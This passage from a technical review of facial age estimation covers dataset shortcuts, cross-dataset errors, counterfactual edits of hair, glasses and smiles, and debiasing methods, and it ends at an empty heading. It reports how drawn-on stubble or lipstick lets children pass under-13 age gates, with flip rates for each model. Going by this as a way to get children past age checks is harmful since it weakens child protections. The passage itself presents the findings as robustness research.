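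The benchmark also measures how much other photographs of the same person help. The best network's error fell from 4.19 to 1.40 years when it was given up to ten other mugshots of the person with their ages (at least half the people in MORPH have no more than two others). The error still fell to 1.81 years when those mugshots were replaced with ones of different people, matched in age to the originals. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ages alone, which were close to the correct answer because the original mugshots were taken within five years of the test image. Recognising the person accounts for only the remaining 0.41 years. A random split of MORPH makes both kinds of information available.

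### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A subject-exclusive split removes identity as a cue, but the test images still come from the same source as the training images. Paplhám and Franc therefore also tested every network on datasets it had not trained on. These included AFAD, which has about 165,000 faces from a social network, mostly of Asian people aged 15 or over, and CLAP2016, which has fewer than 8,000 images. The paper they cite for CLAP2016 is the one that introduced APPA-REAL.

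The table gives the MAE in years for the standard classification loss, with pre-training on IMDB-WIKI. Figures in parentheses are from same-source tests. The last column averages the results on the six other datasets.

| Trained on | AgeDB | AFAD | CACD2000 | CLAP2016 | FG-NET | MORPH | UTKFace | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgeDB | (5.81) | 7.83 | 5.90 | 6.83 | 10.82 | 4.83 | 8.45 | 7.4 |
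| AFAD | 15.70 | (3.14) | 9.54 | 8.96 | 10.92 | 6.80 | 12.10 | 10.7 |
| CACD2000 | 9.66 | 10.70 | (3.96) | 8.42 | 17.45 | 7.21 | 11.16 | 10.8 |
| CLAP2016 | 7.35 | 5.41 | 6.65 | (4.49) | 5.92 | 4.96 | 5.74 | 6.0 |
| MORPH | 9.66 | 6.69 | 8.53 | 6.90 | 9.45 | (2.81) | 8.97 | 8.4 |
| UTKFace | 6.61 | 5.51 | 6.56 | 4.82 | 4.78 | 5.09 | (4.38) | 5.6 |

The networks trained on UTKFace and CLAP2016 did best on other datasets, which Paplhám and Franc attribute to the wider range of images in those two training sets. They name AFAD and MORPH as the worst training sets. CACD2000 was similarly poor in their results, since the network trained on it did no better than the MORPH network on any dataset that neither had been trained on, and usually did worse. The three training sets that gave the lowest errors when networks were tested on the same dataset (MORPH, AFAD and CACD2000) also gave the highest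 errors on other datasets.

None of the specialised loss functions significantly reduced the error on other datasets. For example, networks trained on MORPH and tested on UTKFace had errors between 8.80 and 9.40 years, and the standard loss gave 8.97. Pre-training helped much more, as the standard-loss network's error was 11.92 years when it started from random weights.

But more pre-training did not always help. Paplhám and Franc also used the frozen features of FaRL, an existing network trained on 50 million face images from the web. With these features, the error of the MORPH-trained system on AFAD fell from 6.69 to 4.67 years, but the error of the CACD2000-trained system on FG-NET rose from 17.45 to 19.63 years.

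### Other reasons for a high error

Shortcuts could explain these numbers, since a shortcut is a rule that fails when conditions change. But several other things also change from one dataset to the next, and each of them can raise the error of a network that uses only facial ageing.

Some datasets are harder than others. The MORPH network's error rises from 2.81 years on mugshots to 9.66 on AgeDB, an increase of 6.85. But even the network trained on AgeDB has an error of 5.81 on it, so 3.00 years of the increase reflect harder photographs and only 3.85 reflect the change of training set. The AgeDB network also has a lower error on MORPH (4.83) than on its own test images (5.81), which is better explained by easier photographs than by a better rule for mugshots.

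Age range accounts for the worst error in the table, 17.45 for the CACD2000 network on FG-NET. CACD2000 has nobody under 14, while FG-NET includes newborns. If a network never predicts an age below 14, it misses a four-year-old by at least ten years. The UTKFace network, which trained on people aged 0 to 116, had an error of 4.78 on FG-NET.

Even within the training age range, networks' predictions skew towards the middle. After training on AgeDB, SwinAge overestimated the ages of people under 20 by 4.8 years on average and underestimated those of people 60 or over by 3.7. A test set with more people at either end will therefore give a higher error. Sandhaus and Keller's error on MORPH was 1.62 years for people aged 15 to 19 and 9.56 for those aged 65 to 69, an age group with only 56 training images.

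Paplhám and Franc give the most weight to ethnic mix as an explanation for the failure, because AFAD shows mainly Asian people and MORPH mainly African Americans. Ethnic mix probably matters, but it can't be the main cause on every dataset. Although MORPH has only 154 images of Asian people, the network trained on it had a lower error on AFAD than on any other dataset it had not trained on. Its excess error over a network trained on the target dataset was 3.55 years on AFAD and 4.59 years on UTKFace.

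The datasets also differ in how their ages were labeled. AFAD's ages come from a site that required users to be at least 15 but did not check. According to Paplhám and Franc, DEX estimated UTKFace's ages and people then verified them. *MeInTime* (2026) also describes these ages as model predictions, so a network trained on UTKFace learns partly to imitate DEX. *MeInTime* adds that UTKFace has no identity labels, and Hiba and Keller call AFAD's identities unknown. The subject-exclusive splits that Paplhám and Franc list for these two datasets therefore deserve less trust than the one for MORPH.

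Paplhám and Franc trained the same type of network on two cleaned versions of IMDB-WIKI and tested both on the other datasets. The average errors were nearly equal, at 6.28 and 6.36 years, but on FG-NET one network had an error of 10.32 years and the other 6.09. The two versions differ in their labels but may also have kept different photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. It does show that the choice of cleaned version can change the error on another dataset by four years, with no change to the network.

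Datasets also differ in cameras, poses and image preparation, and some of these differences are easy to correct. The published SwinAge network had an MAE of 6.99 years on the Aadhaar photographs. The Aadhaar team kept the face recognition part fixed and retrained only the last fifth of the network, which reduced the error to 2.94 years. The fixed part must already have captured plenty of information about ageing, but the published network did not convert it into the right ages for these photographs.

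### How to separate the causes

A researcher who suspects a shortcut should first train a second network of the same design on the new dataset, with no person in both the training and test sets, and use its error there as the baseline. The researcher should then choose test photographs that match the original training set's proportions of ages, genders and ethnic groups. If the gap in error disappears after matching, it came from the different mix of people.

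The direction of the remaining errors is more informative than their size. For example, if a network trained on MORPH relies too heavily on grey hair, it should overestimate the ages of grey-haired 50-year-olds in AgeDB and underestimate those of dark-haired 50-year-olds, by more than the baseline network does. Unfamiliar cameras or noisy labels would raise the error in both groups, but there would be no reason for the errors to depend on hair colour.

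To confirm the cause, the researcher would retrain the network on a sample of MORPH in which hair colour is less closely tied to age, and test it on the same AgeDB photographs. A smaller difference between the grey-haired and dark-haired groups would suggest that the training data caused the error. This test requires hair labels for both datasets and enough dark-haired older people in MORPH, which has few old people of any kind.

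### How much of the head to show

Paplhám and Franc also varied how they prepared the images, this time testing each network only on the dataset it was trained on. Aligning the face by straightening it and fixing its position and size, instead of just cropping to the detected box, lowered the error by at most 0.19 years. Raising the resolution from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels had a much larger effect, lowering the error from 8.43 to 5.81 years on AgeDB and from 11.34 to 4.49 years on CLAP2016.

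Their comparison of three crops is the most directly relevant to incidental cues. On every dataset except CACD2000, most of the improvement over the tightest crop came before the crop included any hair.

| Part of the head shown | AgeDB | AFAD | CACD2000 | CLAP2016 | MORPH | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes and mouth | 6.06 | 3.17 | 4.02 | 5.06 | 2.88 | 4.63 |
| Chin to forehead | 5.84 | 3.11 | 4.00 | 4.49 | 2.79 | 4.44 |
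| Whole head | 5.81 | 3.14 | 3.96 | 4.49 | 2.81 | 4.38 |

Widening the middle crop to the whole head adds the hair, the ears and some background. This lowered the error by 0.06 years at most, and on MORPH and AFAD it raised the error slightly. The increase on AFAD occurred because its images don't include the whole head, so the wider crop filled the missing area with black bars. When the test photographs come from the same dataset as the training photographs, hair and background therefore add little to the accuracy the network gets from the face.

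The network may still use the hair and surroundings, even though they reduce its error on UTKFace by only 0.06 years. Suppose it makes one age estimate from the face and another from the hair and surroundings, then averages them with the weights that minimize error. If the errors of the two estimates are unrelated, a gain of 0.06 years corresponds to a weight of about 3% on the hair and surroundings. A wig that raised the second estimate by 40 years would then add about one year to the predicted age.

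But the errors are surely related, because people who look old for their age often have greyer hair too. If the two estimates were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.95, the best rule would be to average them. The gain would again be about 0.06 years, but the wig would add 20 years to the combined estimate. This is an extreme case, since hair is surely a poorer guide to age than a face, but the same small gain is consistent with both cases.

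The wider crop also makes the face smaller, since the image stays at 256 by 256 pixels. On UTKFace, raising the resolution from 128 to 256 lowered the error by 0.43 years, so the lost detail could easily hide a benefit from the hair.

Testing the three crops on other datasets would reveal more. If the background helped only because of how one dataset was collected, as the Adience heatmaps suggested it might, the whole-head network should lose more accuracy than the others on a new dataset. The test would not show whether the network relies too heavily on hair. Grey hair goes with age in every dataset, so the network could rely on it far too much and still keep its small lead everywhere. Measuring that reliance requires paired images in which only the hair has been edited.

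## Hair, glasses, expression and lighting, changed one at a time

Researchers can measure how heavily an estimator relies on grey hair by making a paired edit, which changes only the hair in a photograph. Any difference between the two predictions then comes from the hair. Sarridis and colleagues use this method to test stubble and cosmetics on children's photographs, and other teams have applied it to hair, glasses, clothing and lighting.

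For an estimator f, a photograph x and its edited copy x′, the shift is

Δ = f(x′) − f(x).

Both predictions are for the same person, so most of the estimator's other errors cancel. If it guesses a woman's age four years too low in both versions, that error doesn't affect the difference between the two predictions. The comparison doesn't require her real age, so it works with any portrait.

The average change in estimated age over many faces can be zero even when the estimator is very sensitive to an edit. If greying the hair raises the estimate by six years for half the faces and lowers it by six for the other half, the changes cancel out. Researchers therefore need the average absolute change as well as the average signed change.

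### Searching for the cues that matter

Researchers choosing which cues to edit may not think of an important one. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) describes StylEx, a system built at Google that looks for such cues automatically. It uses an image generator called StyleGAN2, which builds a face from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Many of the coordinates each control a single visible feature, so changing one number can add a moustache and leave most of the face unchanged.

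Lang and colleagues trained the generator to copy photographs while taking account of the classifier they wanted to explain. The generator receives a compressed description of each photograph together with the classifier's output for it. Training penalises the generator if the classifier scores the copy differently from the original, which discourages it from leaving out details that the classifier uses. A search then finds the influential coordinates:

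1. Raise and lower every coordinate on photographs that the classifier puts in one class, and record how far its output moves towards the other class.
2. Keep the coordinate with the largest average effect.
3. Set aside the photographs that this one change is enough to explain, and repeat the search on the rest.

One of Lang and colleagues' classifiers sorted portraits into "perceived young" and "perceived old" with at least 95% accuracy. The top coordinate in the search controlled glasses, and all participants in a user study used that word to describe what it changed. On 1,000 randomly chosen portraits, changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's answer for 93.9%. Those coordinates could include wrinkles and other real signs of ageing, which a good classifier should respond to, so not all of these reversals are necessarily evidence of shortcut learning. Lang and colleagues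 also point out that their edits show how the classifier behaves, which need not match how age and appearance are related in reality.

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, also found that glasses affect the predictions of a network that estimates age as a number. They chose a target age, such as 80, and altered a portrait step by step until the network's prediction reached it. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures, kept the altered portrait realistic. The altered portraits repeatedly gained glasses, so Ha and Bender tested glasses directly by masking the area around the eyes and painting in a pair. The predicted age rose by about seven years on average.

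The painted glasses are better evidence than the search, because everything outside the mask stayed the same. But the masked area also contains the crow's feet, and repainting it may have changed them. Repainting the same area without adding glasses would measure how much of the seven years comes from the repainting itself.

### Edits made by hand

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* presents a tool that lets users edit a portrait and see how the prediction changes. The user picks a reference photograph, ideally of someone of the same gender and a similar age who faces the same way, and mixes some of its features into the portrait. The tool also uses StyleGAN2, but the user chooses the edits and can reject any that go wrong.

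The tests on the FairFace age model covered four portraits. Greying one man's hair raised his predicted age considerably, while removing his facial hair had no consistent effect. Giving a child more hair also raised the predicted age considerably. The prediction was slightly higher with darker skin in one portrait and did not change consistently in others, though skin colour and lighting are hard to separate in a photograph.

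Removing glasses made little difference, and in no clear direction. This seems to contradict the other two studies, but the glasses edits covered only two of the four portraits, and the three models were trained on different photographs. StylEx and the method of Ha and Bender also search for whatever changes the prediction most, so glasses appeared in their results because they mattered to those particular models. Together, the three studies suggest that some age models rely heavily on glasses and others hardly at all, so a finding about one model does not reliably apply to another.

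Four portraits are too few to show how many years grey hair adds on average, even for this one model. The result for the child is also hard to interpret, because a fuller head of hair is a real sign that a baby has grown into a toddler. The lighting edits sometimes changed the estimate noticeably, but they are hard to interpret too, because light from the side deepens the shadows in wrinkles and so can change how old the face looks as well as how bright it is.

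### When an edit changes more than it should

The main weakness of generated edits is that changing the hair may also change the face. The features of the child who was given hair changed slightly, as did those of some people whose skin colour the user had changed. An automatic makeup edit, which the same study tried on a smile classifier, also altered face shape and facial hair.

Generators learn from photographs in which grey hair usually appears with lined skin, so a generator that makes hair grey may also add lines to the face. The editing tool can therefore introduce the same confusion of hair with skin that the test was meant to detect in the estimator.

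Newer tools that edit photographs from written instructions also make changes that weren't requested. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six of them with instructions about hair, glasses, hats and head position, and evaluated about a million images. The tools made an average of 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. The most common ones involved hair, such as a new hair colour when the instruction asked only for a new hairstyle. The tools also made more unrequested changes to old faces than to young ones, which is a problem for anyone testing the effect of grey hair.

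A minority of bad edits can distort the average shift in predicted age. Suppose greying the hair by itself adds three years, but in one edit out of four the tool also adds stubble, which adds eight more. The average shift is then five years, two of which come from the stubble. The median shift is still three, so the median is safer when a minority of the edits have gone wrong.

Nair and colleagues offer two ways of catching such changes. Their overediting matrix covers 35 feature categories, with rows for the changes the instruction asked for and columns for the changes the tool made. Their identity score uses face-recognition software to measure how closely an edited face resembles other photographs of the same person.

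Neither the matrix nor the identity score is enough for a test of age estimation. The matrix covers hair, beards, moustaches, hats, glasses and head position, but not skin or face shape, where changes matter most here. Face-recognition software has to match photographs taken years apart, so a face that gains a few wrinkles may still get a high identity score.

A more direct remedy is to paste the original face back into the edited picture, so that only the hair differs. This may leave a visible seam, but a researcher can measure the seam's effect by pasting the face into a version with unchanged hair colour. Without pasting, the researcher can at least run the portrait through the tool with no change requested and subtract any resulting shift in the age estimate. Changing dark hair to another colour with no link to age would reveal the side effects of hair edits in general, but not wrinkles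 that the tool adds only when it makes hair grey.

### The same person with and without a smile

Comparing two real photographs of the same person tests the effect of expression without an image generator. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, used 480 portraits of 240 people of known age, each photographed once with a neutral face and once smiling. Between 2020 and 2022, they uploaded the portraits to 21 age-estimation services and apps, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. For comparison, 30 students guessed the ages, each seeing only one picture of each person so that nobody could remember an earlier guess.

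The table shows how much older or younger people looked when they smiled, as the change in average estimated age.

| Age of the person | 21 systems, women | 21 systems, men | 30 students, women | 30 students, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | +3.1 years | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 40–60 | +0.3 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| 60–80 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Smiling made young adults look older to both the students and the software, and the effect was more than twice as large for the software. Ganel and colleagues attribute this to the creases that a smile makes around the eyes, which stand out on a smooth face but add little to an old one. The software judged older people to be younger when they smiled. Ganel and colleagues speculate that it may rely too much on the upper part of the face, since people showed a similar pattern when judging older faces in masks.

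Systems differ widely in ways the averages don't show. The Chinese service Face++ estimated young women's average age as 30.3 when they had a neutral expression and 41.1 when they smiled. EyeFace estimated that the smiling women were almost two years younger than those with neutral expressions. A buyer who tested an estimator only on passport-style portraits could easily miss a ten-year error on smiling faces.

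Studies disagree about whether smiling makes people look older or younger to human viewers. *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research* (2026) found that raters judged happy faces to be 30.8 years old on average and neutral faces 33.8. Some earlier studies of real people also found that smiling faces look younger. However, the 2026 faces came from an image generator, which may produce younger faces when prompted for happy ones. One of the earlier studies showed raters the same people with several expressions, so their memory of one picture could have influenced their judgment of the next. Ganel's pairs of real photos are stronger evidence because separate viewers rated the smiling and neutral versions.

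### Newer models

Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) consider the 2022 comparison probably outdated. In *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, they ran ten openly available estimators on the 240 neutral portraits. The software's guesses were more consistent than the students' up to about age 70, but it underestimated the ages of middle-aged and older people by more than the students did. They did not repeat the test with smiling faces, so the improvement may not extend to those.

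Their figures are still useful for interpreting paired edits. The oldest third of the people were on average about 46 years older than the youngest third. MiVOLO v2, a newer version of the face-and-body model, estimated a gap of about 43 years, but DeepFace estimated only 21 because it overestimated young people's ages and greatly underestimated old people's. A year of DeepFace's output therefore corresponds to roughly two years of actual age difference. If a pair of glasses raised both models' estimates by three years, the models would look equally sensitive, but the shift would correspond to about three years of ageing for MiVOLO v2 and between six and seven for DeepFace.

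Photographs taken before and after cosmetic treatment are another kind of real pair. Botulinum toxin smooths wrinkles by relaxing facial muscles, and *AI-Based Quantification of Botulinum Neurotoxin-Induced Facial Changes* (2026) tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, on photographs from before and after treatment. After treatment, GPT-5.4 Pro's average age estimate fell from 41.3 to 37.6 years. Grok 4.1's fell by 1.4 years and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's did not change.

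An average change in estimated age near zero could mean that a model relied on parts of the face the treatment didn't affect, or that increases for some patients cancelled out decreases for others. As with makeup, the treatment should lower an estimate of apparent age but not one of real age.

### Errors learned from human viewers

Many estimators learn from human guesses instead of birth dates, and this gives them another way to go wrong about smiles and makeup. Suppose that a smile leads viewers to guess a young woman's age one year too high. Her label is then

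label = real age + 1 if she smiles, and real age if she doesn't.

A network that perfectly fits these human guesses of age has learned to add a year for a smile. More photographs would not help, because their labels would contain the same error, and testing would not reveal the error if the test labels were also human guesses.

This differs from a cue produced by data collection, such as the younger women in the IMDb photographs. There the labels can be correct, and the problem is which people the collection includes. Collecting equal numbers of men and women at every age removes the link between sex and age. Balancing smiles in the same way would not remove the extra year, because every smiling face would still have a label that was too high. Developers would have to correct the labels or replace them with real ages.

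Networks trained on real ages can still misjudge the ages of smiling faces if they treat temporary creases as permanent ones. Ganel and colleagues argued in 2022 that software has no beliefs about smiling, so its errors must come from the faces. That argument is weaker for any of the 21 systems trained on human guesses, which could have reproduced their raters' errors. But the software's error for young adults was more than twice as large as the students', so copying alone is unlikely to explain it.

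To find out how much viewers' guesses depend on such things, Clapés, Bilici and colleagues (2018), in *From apparent to real age*, added labels to the APPA-REAL photographs, which have an average of about 38 guesses each. One person labelled everyone's gender, ethnic group, makeup and expression, and whether the picture was old or modern. Clapés and colleagues then compared the average guess with the real age in each group:

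- Viewers guessed girls aged 13 to 18 about five years too old. They began to underestimate women's ages from about 20, but men's only from about 35.
- People with makeup looked younger than their real age if they were over 27 and older if they were under 24.
- People in old photographs looked older than they were.
- Neutral faces led to smaller errors than other expressions.

These comparisons involve different people, so they can't isolate one cue as a paired edit can. Of the 1,661 people with makeup, 1,644 were women, so some of the apparent effect of makeup may be an effect of gender. Old photographs were also more common in the makeup group (14%) than in the group without makeup (6%).

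An estimator that uses the photo-date shortcut guesses people in old pictures too young, while one that has copied human viewers' errors should guess them too old. Adding a 1970s colour cast to a modern portrait could therefore also help to tell the two faults apart. The evidence that human viewers overestimate ages in old pictures is thin, though, because only 601 of the photographs were old.

Clapés and colleagues also tried to correct the errors after training. They took the predictions of a network trained on human guesses and added the average gap between real and guessed age for people like the one in the picture. For one 36-year-old, a correction of 3.2 years raised the prediction from 32 to 35.2. For a 60-year-old whose predicted age was 27, the ten-year correction was far too small. Over the whole test set, the mean absolute error (MAE) fell from 13.6 years to 12.1 with one correction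 curve for everyone, and to 11.8 with separate curves for each level of makeup. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the general tendency to guess young people too old and old people too young. The network was also very inaccurate before correction compared with the viewers, whose average guesses missed by only 6.0 years.

Jacques Junior and colleagues built the correction into the network itself. It first predicts the age that viewers would guess, using the labels for gender, race, makeup and happiness, then uses the same labels to convert that guess into a real age. An otherwise identical network without the labels, trained on viewers' guesses and tested against real age, had an error of 7.52 years instead of 7.48, a difference of only about two weeks. A system in everyday use would also need other software to supply the labels, and that software would make its own errors.

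Their results by expression do fit the idea of an inherited error, because smiling made the network worse at estimating people's real age but no worse at predicting viewers' guesses. The full network's error against real age was 7.6 years for happy faces and 7.0 for neutral ones. Its error against the viewers' guesses was 6.1 years for happy faces and 6.2 for neutral ones.

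## Drawn-on beards and lipstick on children's photographs

Smiles and glasses can shift an age estimate by several years without the person intending it, but a child at an age gate may try to look older. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published a test of four cues a child could add on purpose. They drew beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick onto photographs of children and checked whether age estimators still put the children under 13.

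### How the test works

The photographs show children aged 6 to 12 from UTKFace, the 4–6 and 8–13 age groups from Adience, and the 3–9 age group from FairFace. Software found landmarks on each face and used them to place the cues. It drew one cue on each copy of a photograph. The drawings are deliberately crude, but unlike generated edits they leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so any change in the prediction must come from the drawn marks.

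Sarridis and colleagues ran seven openly available models on these pictures. The FairFace model, ViT-Age and MiVOLO were trained to estimate age from faces, though MiVOLO can also use the body. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 were trained to match images with captions, and a developer then trained them further to sort faces into age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are general vision-language models, so the researchers asked them how old the person appeared to be.

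The main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (children put under 13 before the edit and at 13 or over after it) / (children put under 13 before the edit).

The flip rate excludes children whom a model had already misjudged before any edit. On average, the models estimated that 12% of the children were 13 or older in the unedited photographs, and MetaCLIP2 made this error for 32% of the children from UTKFace. The flip rate also counts only changes from under 13 to 13 or older. Eye makeup changed the estimate in that direction for about four of every 100 children and in the opposite direction for about three, so the share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point.

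Whether an estimate flips also depends on how close it was to 13 to begin with, so two models that add the same number of years for stubble can have quite different flip rates.

### Drawn cues and realistic ones

Stubble had the largest effect, with an average flip rate of 20.8% across all models and datasets, followed by lipstick at 9.9%. Sarridis and colleagues then repeated the test using an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, to repaint part of the face so that the cue looked real.

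| Cue added | Flip rate, drawn | Average change in estimated age, drawn | Flip rate, photorealistic | Average change in estimated age, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 36.3% | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 | 8.8% | +1.3 |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | −0.2 | 9.8% | +0.8 |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 | 15.7% | +2.3 |

The moustache's effect differed most between the drawn and realistic versions. The drawn moustache had almost no effect, perhaps because the models did not recognize it as a moustache, but the realistic one flipped the classification of about one child in six. Lipstick had no greater effect when it looked real. The photorealistic results should be read with some caution, because the generator may also have changed the skin or the jaw, and a generated beard may be fuller than drawn stubble.

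The drawn moustache is an accidental control for whether any unfamiliar mark on a face raises the age estimate. It slightly lowered MiVOLO's average estimate on two of the three datasets, while stubble raised it by about seven to nine years. So an unfamiliar mark isn't enough to raise the estimate, at least for MiVOLO. Stubble covers more of the face than a moustache, so a better control would be a patch of similar dots on the forehead.

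### Seven models, seven different weaknesses

| Model | Error on unedited photographs (MAE, years) | Stubble flip rate, UTKFace | Stubble flip rate, Adience | Stubble flip rate, FairFace | Lipstick flip rate, average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 61.0% | 42.5% | 61.4% | 10.9% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 | 37.3% | 10.1% | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| FairFace model | 3.4 | 19.0% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
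| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 | 23.6% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 | 21.0% | 16.2% | 11.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 | 16.5% | 7.4% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 | 7.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

MiVOLO has by far the highest flip rates for stubble; the other six models average about 15%. MiVOLO's 61.4% on the FairFace photographs is particularly striking because those children are at most nine years old. Stubble added 8.6 years to its estimates there, enough to move a six-year-old it had judged correctly to 14 or 15. The FairFace flip rate is also unaffected by labelling problems in the other two datasets. Adience's 8–13 group can include 13-year-olds, for whom "13 or over" is correct, and UTKFace's ages began as a model's estimates.

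SigLIP2 has a different weakness, lipstick, which flipped 39.5% of its correct answers on UTKFace, almost twice as many as stubble did. Its sensitivity to stubble was fairly ordinary, so testing only for beards would miss this.

A model's mean absolute error (MAE) on unedited photographs does little to predict its flip rate. LLaVA-1.6, ViT-Age and the FairFace model have nearly the same MAE, between 3.2 and 3.4 years, but their average flip rates for stubble are 3%, 23% and 19%. MetaCLIP2 is much less accurate than the FairFace model but has a similar flip rate.

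Sensitivity to one change doesn't predict sensitivity to another. *Botox Detection and Face Analytics Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared real photographs of 390 people before and after cosmetic injections. The FairFace model's estimates fell by 1.43 years on average, while MiVOLO's stayed stable. MiVOLO therefore isn't fragile in general, which makes it more likely that it relies on specific features such as beards.

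It is unclear why LLaVA-1.6 did so well. Sarridis and colleagues suggest its training data or design as the reason, but tested neither. It may also have recognised the crude marks as drawings. The photorealistic results could help settle this, but they are averaged over all seven models.

### Differences between groups of children

On the FairFace photographs, predictions flipped more often for girls than for boys with every cue. The gap was widest for lipstick (10.2% for girls and 7.8% for boys) and eye makeup (4.8% and 2.4%). The gap for stubble (19.2% and 17.9%) could be chance.

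Results differed more between ethnic groups. Stubble flipped the prediction for 24.0% of Indian children and 23.7% of Black children, compared with 17.7% of white children and 13.9% of East Asian children. Lipstick flipped it for 11.4% of Black children and 6.1% of East Asian children. The published error margins imply that this test included only about 1,300 children, an average of fewer than 200 per ethnic group, so small differences mean little, but the ten-point gap between Indian and East Asian children for stubble is harder to dismiss.

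The flip rates could differ between groups because the models give a beard more weight on some faces, or because their estimates already differ before the beard is added. If a model already guesses Indian children a year or two older than East Asian children of the same age, more of the Indian children start close to 13, and the same shift flips more of them. Comparing the average change in estimated age for each group would separate the two explanations, but Sarridis and colleagues break down only the flip rates. Either way, an age check protects children less well in the groups with higher flip rates.

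### Why a real sign of adulthood is unsafe

A beard is evidence that someone is an adult, but a child can draw one on, which can mislead an age estimator at an age gate.

Suppose that 20% of people aged 13 or over have visible facial hair, and 0.1% of younger children do. Facial hair is then 200 times as common in the older group. Suppose also that the other features of a particular face are 20 times as common among children under 13. If the two groups are equally common and the cues are independent, the odds are 200 to 20 that the person is 13 or over, a probability of 91%. This conclusion is correct for ordinary photographs, because a young-looking face with a beard usually belongs to a young man.

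If 5% of the younger children at the gate draw on facial hair, it becomes only about four times as common in the older group, and the correct probability that the same face belongs to that group falls to 16%. An estimator trained on ordinary photographs still returns 91% because the face and beard look the same as before, even though the beard is now likely to be drawn on.

Adding more ordinary photographs to the training data would not stop a model from using beards as a sign of adulthood, because real beards are correlated with adulthood in every source of pictures. The correlation weakens only in photographs of people trying to disguise their age, and face datasets contain few of those.

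Ignoring facial hair would also reduce accuracy very little at a threshold of 13. Hardly any boy has a beard at 14, so facial hair barely helps to tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old. It mostly confirms the age of grown men, whose faces already show it. At a threshold of 18 it is more useful, and an estimator that ignored it would misjudge more young men. Estimators also rely on it at that threshold. In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that a beard was the strongest single cue across eight models. On average, it led a model to classify as adults 47% of the people it had previously put under 18.

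### Retraining only the last step

Sarridis and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training a small two-layer classifier on each model's frozen features to predict whether a person is under 13. They trained it on photographs from FairFace, plus edited copies of children's pictures equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the number of children's photographs.

With so few edited pictures, the training method matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs of children have drawn stubble, and the classifier's average loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure answers, is 0.1 on the ordinary pictures and 2.3 on the stubble pictures.

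Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) lowers the average loss over all photographs. Here that average is 0.122, of which the stubble pictures contribute only 0.023. A change that cut the loss on the stubble pictures to 0.1 would still raise the average if it also raised the loss on the ordinary pictures from 0.10 to 0.13. The classifier with the lowest average loss may therefore still get the stubble pictures wrong.

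GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average with the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The same change now lowers the target from 2.3 to 0.13, so training keeps it. The method requires a group label for every training picture and a network that does not fit those pictures too closely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found the second requirement in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Blond men made up under 1% of the training set. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. GroupDRO at first did no better on that group, because the network had fitted every training picture almost perfectly, leaving almost no loss to lower in any group. When they stopped training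 early, GroupDRO reached 88.3% on the worst group and 91.8% on average.

BPA (short for bias pseudo-attribute) needs no group labels. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, first train an ordinary network and sort the pictures in each class into clusters by their features, much as Barbano and colleagues did to replace gender labels. A second network then trains with a weight on each picture:

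weight of a picture in cluster k = (average loss in cluster k) / (number of pictures in cluster k).

If the 100 stubble pictures form their own cluster, each gets a weight of 2.3/100, and each ordinary picture gets 0.1/9,900, so one stubble picture counts about 2,300 times as much as an ordinary one. The weights change during training as the losses fall. On the same celebrity photographs, Seo and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether a face was labelled "young", with gender as the possible shortcut. Accuracy on the worst group was 52.8% with ordinary training and 74.3% with BPA, close to the 76.3% reached by GroupDRO, which was given the gender labels.

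### What the repair achieved

Sarridis and colleagues measured the share of children each new classifier correctly identified as under 13 for each of the four kinds of edit, and used the lowest share as its score. Scores improved most with MiVOLO's features.

| Edited copies, as a share of children's photographs | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.2% | 71.0% | 93.0% |
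| 5% | 73.9% | 70.4% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 81.4% | 70.7% | 92.3% |

At 1%, BPA had the best worst-case score for all seven models. For the other six, that score was between 89.2% and 95.6%, compared with 78.0% to 89.2% under ordinary training. The flip rate for stubble on MiVOLO's features fell to 3.7%, about 31 points lower than with ordinary training.

The 59.2% is already an improvement on MiVOLO as published, which classified only 29.8% of the FairFace children with drawn-on stubble as under 13. The new classifier achieved this with ordinary training, but Sarridis and colleagues do not report a version trained without any edited pictures, so the edited 1% may explain only part of the gain.

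BPA's advantage shrank as the number of edited pictures grew. At 10%, ordinary training did better than BPA on features from Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, and BPA's result for MiVOLO varied by about seven points between runs. GroupDRO's result for MiVOLO stayed near 71% regardless of the number of edited pictures. A developer who can make edited pictures easily may do nearly as well by making more of them and using ordinary training.

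### What the new classifiers may have learned

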